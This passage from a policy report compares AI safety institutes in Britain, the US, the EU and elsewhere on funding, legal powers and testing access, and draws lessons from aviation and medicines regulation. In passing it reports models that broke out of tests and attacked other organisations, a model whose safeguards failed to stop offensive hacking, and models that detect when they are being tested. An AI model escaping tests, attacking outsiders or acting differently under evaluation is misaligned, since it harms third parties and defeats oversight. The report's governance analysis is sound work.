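The British figures come from Mint's *AI oversight* and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Estimates of how far US funding trails differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the US center's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The loan explains most of the difference, since UK AISI's £66 million (roughly $88 million) is nearly nine times $10 million but about six times $15 million.

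The US center's funding has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would double it, but the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

Money affects whom an institute can hire, though no government matches AI companies' pay. UK AISI pays most staff up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, The New York Times reports. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, whereas the US center employs only US citizens. None of the US center's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The center still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models.

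### What the EU can demand

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. But the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

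If the office suspects a problem, it can proceed in stages:

1. It requests documents and other information, and can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. If it finds a breach, it can order corrections, impose a fine or cut off the model's access to the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding.

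The European Commission can insist on much more access than other institutes can. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. UK AISI gets deep access to some models, but only when the developer agrees, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models were trained.

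The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission has not named the companies that received those requests. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

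In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

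The EU's powers under the AI Act may not give it early access to models. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. UK AISI has no legal powers but has regularly tested models before release.

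The office also needs enough people to use its powers. In July it added 38 staff to monitor companies, as McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), and it hopes to recruit about 40 more in 2027 if the budget allows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office buys some of the expertise it lacks through tenders, including one for €9.08 million, described in the EU AI Act Newsletter, for outside help with five areas of risk and with testing software.

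### The smaller institutes

The smaller institutes' mandates vary, as the Centre for Future Generations described in 2024. Japan's institute designs evaluations, studies possible standards and works with foreign counterparts. Singapore's institute also works on ways to show where online content came from, and has to balance safety against promoting innovation. In France, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory jointly develop evaluations and provide the facilities to run them.

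The institutes' budgets are hard to compare. Canada's institute received C$50 million for five years from 2024, or about C$10 million a year. The research centre that became Singapore's institute received a S$50 million grant in 2022. A think tank could not establish what Japan or France was spending.

Of these seven, Singapore has had by far the largest role in the Network, leading much of the second and third joint exercises and building testing software. Japan, South Korea and Kenya had smaller roles in the exercises.

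Australia opened its institute in 2026. The government plans to have it advise a regulator with binding powers, which could soon give it unusual influence for a new body.

### China's counterpart

China has a counterpart outside the Network. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) mentions China's AI Safety Network as an early example of a second wave of institutes, which might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI. By May 2026, The New York Times was listing China among the countries with an institute similar to UK AISI.

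The Chinese institute's known contact with the Network's members is mostly indirect. Chinese researchers helped write the 2026 Singapore Consensus as individuals. The Chinese government nominated an adviser to the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and it has agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States. None of these arrangements is a public exchange of test results between institutes.

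Members therefore learn about Chinese models mainly by testing them. In July 2026 UK AISI and the US center jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the US commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). This approach works only while leading Chinese developers publish their models. If one kept its best model private, foreign institutes would need Chinese cooperation to test it, which they do not seem to have.

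### What changed after 2025

The British and American governments both moved their institutes towards security in 2025. UK AISI began to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud, and gained partners including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to Security Informed.

Most of UK AISI's prominent results since its renaming concern hacking, biology and safeguards. But models also became much better at hacking in this period, so the institute would probably have tested hacking more even under its old name. It has also done some broader research, including a 2025 study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

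Britain continued its international work under the security mandate. UK AISI led the hacking part of the third joint exercise, became the Network's coordinator and helped produce its guide. A government can evidently focus an institute on national security and still let it convene others.

American engagement is harder to interpret. The US role in the joint exercises was already shrinking by February 2025, four months before the US center got its new mandate, so the change of president that January better explains the decline. The center later hosted the Network's San Diego meeting and assessed Kimi K3 with the British, so cooperation continued where it suited both governments.

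The new American priorities affected what the center tested. Its mandate includes assessing adversaries' models, and the administration also directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The center continued to test American models too.

In June 2026, a year after the new mandate, White House officials restricted what CAISI could publish. The restriction was not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared the next month, but Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already asked the White House to let it resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). This suggests that an institute's written mandate can matter less than who supervises it from day to day.

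### What explains the differences

#### Mandate and money

Since mid-2025, UK AISI and the US center have had similar testing mandates. Both concentrate on security risks, rely on voluntary access and lack regulatory powers. But Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that the US center had, a difference their mandates cannot easily explain.

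Money and staff probably explain some of the difference between the institutes. But the US center found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 on a $10 million budget, so a small budget does not rule out valuable work. More money probably helps most with repeated testing, such as UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards. The safety documents are also an incomplete record of the US center's work, because it can test in classified settings and report its findings privately.

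Political support may matter as much as money. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. The US center has been much less stable. The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became the center's director in April 2026, his successor resigned in July, and in November the head of NIST was still acting director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. Some critics told ABC News that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and funding.

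#### Law

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed both the British government and the EU, but only Britain had tested it. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a different model. The EU had the AI Act but could not yet enforce its duties on model providers, so Britain's skill and relationships were more useful at that point than the law.

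Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and gave it access to Mythos 5 in September. The timing is weak evidence that the new powers helped, because Pisonero Hernández had reported the offer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* before those powers took effect, and the American export ban then delayed access for everyone abroad. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to make the offer, but there is no public evidence that it did.

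#### Location

A government has more power over developers based in its country, but its institute may not share that power. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which Britain could not have done. The US center seems to have tested at least one of them only days before, but Transformer reports that it was "only peripherally involved" in the decision. Senior officials and business leaders whom the president listens to had more influence.

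#### Talent

The EU AI Office had more staff than UK AISI, but its safety unit had fewer than half as many people as UK AISI's technical staff. It also struggled to fill senior posts, and in 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

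Talent is hard to separate from the other factors because good researchers go where they can do interesting work. UK AISI's early access to models probably helps it recruit, and the people it recruits give companies a reason to keep offering access. An institute that starts without access or strong researchers may find it hard to catch up, even with more money.

### Does influence on developers require in-house testing?

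Institutes without legal powers have mostly influenced developers by testing models themselves. In the clearest cases, developers changed a model's safeguards after staff at UK AISI or the US center tested it and found specific flaws. The joint exercises that Singapore helped lead were meant to improve testing methods, so it is unsurprising that they produced useful lessons about testing but no known change by a developer.

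The EU is the main exception because it has made companies answer questions about their security and training data without first publishing a test of its own. But answering questions is a modest change, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not fined a provider over the summer's incidents. Its staff also need enough expertise to recognise an incomplete or misleading answer.

The Commission doesn't need to have all of that expertise in-house. It can appoint outside experts to test a model, after checking whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This could work well if there are enough independent experts, but many of the best testers already work for the companies. An institute with legal powers can therefore influence developers without running every test itself, while one without them has to rely mostly on the quality of its findings.

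### Should small institutes specialise in methods?

The cases give this idea some support, since Singapore, Canada and France all contributed to the Network's work on methods without needing early access to models. A small institute that repeated UK AISI's tests would probably have achieved less with its money.

Preparing a test is a bigger obstacle for a small institute than paying to run it. At the median price of $168 per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network would have cost about $2,000, which any institute could afford. But UK AISI spent five months building the network and also needed secure systems and a version of the model without its cyber safeguards. A small institute would have to duplicate much of that work to check one result.

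Still, repeating a test can be valuable to the Network. Singapore's faulty settings in the 2024 pilot were found because two other institutes had run the same test. And staff who never run difficult tests may write methods that don't work in practice. A small institute could sensibly compromise by specialising in methods but regularly trying them on open-weight models, which it can download without needing permission.

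Nobody has compared the alternatives directly, which would require similar small institutes to spend several years on each. The benefits of Singapore's work are also uncertain, because few people outside the Network are known to use the guide.

### Why ten cases cannot settle it

Ten institutes are too few to separate the effects of mandate, money, law, talent and location. Even if each factor had only two values, such as high and low, there would be 32 combinations, and ten institutes could cover at most ten of them. Only the EU AI Office combines an institute's technical work with the power to fine providers, so any effect of law can't be separated from everything else that is unusual about the EU. Similarly, the United States hosts most of the leading developers, so any effect of location is mixed with its other unusual features.

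Even a large difference between institutes could also be due to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five institutes test models themselves and five do not, and that four of the testers influence developers but only one of the others does. If testing made no difference and five of the ten were influential for unrelated reasons, a gap at least this large in favour of the testers would still appear about 10% of the time.

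The ten cases are also not independent. UK AISI became a model for other governments, several institutes use its software, and at least one of its researchers moved to the EU AI Office. If these institutes produce similar results, the reason may be that they copied the same approach. Governments chose their institutes' roles for reasons that also affect the results. Britain put testing first partly because it had the money and contacts to do it well.

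Tracking changes within one institute may provide better evidence than comparing countries. If Congress gives the US center more money without changing its mandate, researchers can see whether developers then credit it with more findings. The EU AI Office's new powers offer a similar opportunity, but the office announced 38 new enforcement staff two days before those powers took effect, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the extra staff.

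## How aviation and medicines regulators share testing

Aviation and medicines regulators have spent decades deciding when to check a product themselves and when to rely on a foreign authority. People who want AI safety institutes to divide testing among themselves assume the institutes could learn to do the same.

### Proposals that borrow from aviation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's regulator would supervise its own developers, and the organization would check that the country had adopted minimum international standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

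The proposal draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well states oversee aviation. ICAO leaves enforcement to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The FAA makes these assessments itself rather than relying only on ICAO's audits.

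Under this design, foreign inspectors would not need to look inside a developer's systems, so governments would have less reason to fear losing secrets. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. But Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would already be regulating their developers, probably through licences. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing in the United States, so in 2026 an international body would have little federal oversight to certify there. Trager and colleagues also expected governments to withhold some of the technical knowledge behind good standards. A government could recommend a standard without explaining it, but other countries would then have less reason to adopt it.

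*Beyond Training* (2026) takes a different lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. AI testing has no equivalent separation. When UK AISI's hacking test went wrong in July 2026, the institute itself published the incident report.

### How regulators validate a foreign aircraft

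The aviation authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. Other countries usually validate that decision, but they can ask for more data or refuse, as Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft* explains.

The EU and the United States have had an aviation safety agreement in place since May 2011. The detailed rules are in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency). They provide three routes, which the training company Sassofia (2026) describes in plain terms:

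- Acceptance: a minor item, such as a small repair, needs no application to the second authority.
- Streamlined validation: the second authority issues its own certificate based on the first authority's work, after an administrative check.
- Technical validation: the second authority examines parts of the design itself, and looks at more of it when the risk is higher.

These agreements depend on each regulator's judgement of the other authority as well as of the aircraft. In the US–UK procedures published by Britain's CAA, the two regulators state that their certification systems are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible". The EU–US rules also change with experience. A revision signed in September 2017 aimed to make the best use of each authority's expertise, according to ISHN. The current version took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety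 Agreement*.

### What the 737 MAX crashes revealed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused an automated function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

EASA had concentrated on the main novelties others had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical. A second authority that mainly reviews what the first one flags will tend to miss the same problems.

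EASA was relying on the FAA, which did not understand MCAS well either. The FAA asked a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including itself, to review the certification. The panel found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of how MCAS worked and "limited involvement" in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who approved design changes on the FAA's behalf. The FAA was relying on Boeing, which, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA, EASA to collaborate on new airplane certification* (2024), failed to tell it key details of MCAS.

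The rules also let Boeing treat the MAX as a new version of a 1967 aircraft, so parts unaffected by the changes could keep meeting older requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that this process worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effects. It also warns that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

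Other regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

#### What EASA then checked for itself

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. Its head, Patrick Ky, said that it "started from scratch" (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, reviewed the hazard assessments for six systems, and ran its own flight and simulator tests.

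The review found problems well beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved part of the tail without any command from the pilots, so the wiring had to change before the aircraft could fly again. Some of EASA's simulator results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect a type of high-precision navigation, so EASA ran its own simulator tests. The results did not fully meet EASA's regulatory objective, and it prohibited that kind of navigation. For one failure, though, EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

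The FAA published its final approval of the Boeing 737 MAX on 20 November 2020, according to EASA, which cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021. European airlines therefore waited about ten weeks longer than American ones so that EASA could complete its own review.

EASA also got Boeing to agree to improve the sensor system involved in both crashes, starting with the larger 737 MAX 10. The FAA certified that model on 20 October 2026 with an enhanced sensor, as CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports. EASA was only partly responsible for the change, because a 2020 US law and American accident investigators had also called for improvements.

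The crashes made EASA more cautious about relying on the FAA, but it did not stop doing so. In January 2021 Ky told the European Parliament that the EU–US agreement had steadily reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, and that EASA would now be more independent, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). By June 2024 the two agencies had again promised to rely on each other to reduce duplication. Meanwhile, EASA was seeking changes to the flight controls of another Boeing aircraft, the 777X.

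### How regulators share work on medicines

Medicines regulators seldom run the trials of a new drug themselves. The company runs them and submits the results, so regulators can save work by agreeing on what evidence they want. In 1990, regulators and industry groups from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guidelines cover, for example, how to test whether a drug is toxic and how to run a clinical trial. Its Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, gives applications a standard structure.

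A company can therefore send much the same evidence to several regulators, while each decides for itself whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. ICH guidelines matter to companies because regulators adopt them. Regulators have not yet adopted the Network's 2026 testing guide.

Regulators also share factory inspections. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but never fully carried this out. They tried again in 2014, when officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began observing audits of European inspectorates. The European Commission also assessed the FDA. In November 2017 the FDA began recognising inspections by eight EU countries, and by July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement, it recognised inspections by all 28 countries then in the EU. If Irish inspectors have checked a factory in Cork, the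 FDA can usually skip its own routine visit, but it can still go if it has concerns.

Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which began on 1 January 2024, lets the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, rely on another regulator's assessment when deciding whether to approve a medicine. A company can submit that assessment if the medicine already has approval from a trusted regulator, such as those of the United States, the EU or Japan. The MHRA can still refuse approval. It aims to decide within 60 days in simpler cases and 110 days in others, compared with a legal limit of 210 days for a full application. These shorter times are targets, and the clock stops while a company answers questions, so they do not show how much sooner patients get a medicine.

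### Whether AI testing meets the same conditions

To rely on each other's testing, aviation and medicines regulators have needed agreed methods, legal duties on companies, checks on one another, and enough expertise to challenge each other's results. AI testing only partly meets each of these conditions.

#### Agreed methods

AI safety institutes have begun to agree on how to run automated tests, but not on how to test agents or safeguards, and those tests have produced many of the most worrying results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards or the outcomes that drug trials measure.

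AI testing methods also have less time to mature. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received approval almost five years later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If a second institute had spent the first 60 days after Mythos 5's release reviewing a partner's findings on the model, it would have finished 24 days before Mythos 5.1 came out.

Testing only what has changed since the last version would be quicker, but the 737 MAX shows that it can be dangerous. The shortcut is probably riskier for AI, because further training can alter abilities the developer did not mean to change, whereas an aircraft engineer can at least list the parts that a new engine affects.

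#### Legal duties on companies

A company cannot sell an airliner or a new medicine without approval, so it has to answer a regulator's questions. This legal duty does not guarantee honesty, as Boeing showed when it withheld information about MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. But regulators could keep the aircraft grounded until they had the evidence they wanted.

The EU has comparable powers over AI developers, though perhaps only once a model is on the market. UK AISI and the US center do not, so if either doubted a partner's result, it would need the developer's cooperation to retest an unreleased model.

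Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that voluntary arrangements can still be useful, drawing on the history of aviation and nuclear power. Such arrangements may also lead to law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that industry leaders supported the 1926 US law that made some aircraft certification compulsory, because they thought aviation would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. By contrast, the United States required approval of medicines before sale only after a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

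#### Checks on the other authority

There is no public record of one AI safety institute auditing another the way the EU and the United States audited each other's factory inspectors. In the Network's joint exercises, members compared test results but did not assess how well each institute trains its staff, protects secrets or handles conflicts of interest.

Institutes could start by observing one another's tests. In 2024 EASA's new head, Florian Guillermet, planned to propose that the FAA observe safety audits, including those of the European planemaker Airbus. Observing a test costs much less than repeating it. Fully auditing every member would probably take years, and institutes whose leaders and mandates change as often as the US center's would need frequent new audits.

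#### Expertise to challenge a result

EASA could challenge the FAA's judgement because it had its own engineers and test pilots, access to Boeing, and the legal right to keep the aircraft out of Europe. No AI safety institute clearly has all of these. UK AISI has skilled staff but no legal power to block a model. The EU AI Office has that power but is still recruiting, and most of the smaller institutes have neither the staff nor the power.

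Testing skill is also of little use to an institute that cannot access the model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreign organisations, UK AISI could not have repeated an American test on it. Open-weight models avoid this problem, so they are the easiest models for institutes to use to practise relying on each other's test results.

### Where the comparison fails

Aviation and medicines regulators mostly check evidence that companies produce. AI safety institutes often produce the evidence themselves, so a foreign authority may have little to compare their findings with except the developer's safety document.

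The hazards differ too. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, which an aircraft cannot do. Unlike bad weather, attackers search for weaknesses, so a safeguard that passes in June may fail in July because somebody has published a new jailbreak. An institute relying on a partner's test result would need to know how old it was and what attackers had learned since.

Secrecy is a harder problem in AI, although medicines regulators have dealt with part of it. In August 2017 the FDA agreed to share full inspection reports, including companies' trade secrets, with EU regulators. A similar agreement could cover commercial information about AI models, but not classified tests. A partner might receive the conclusion of a classified test without the method, and so be unable to challenge it.

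Political pressure also affects aviation. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) reports that in January 2026 President Trump said all Canadian-made aircraft would lose their US certification until Canada approved several Gulfstream jets. He revived his complaint about Gulfstream after trade talks collapsed in August, and BNN Bloomberg's *Fact check* (2026) called his account misleading. But the FAA appears to have no legal authority to withdraw a certificate for economic reasons. Foreign AI testers have no comparable protection, and in September 2026 the White House apparently made them wait just by asking companies.
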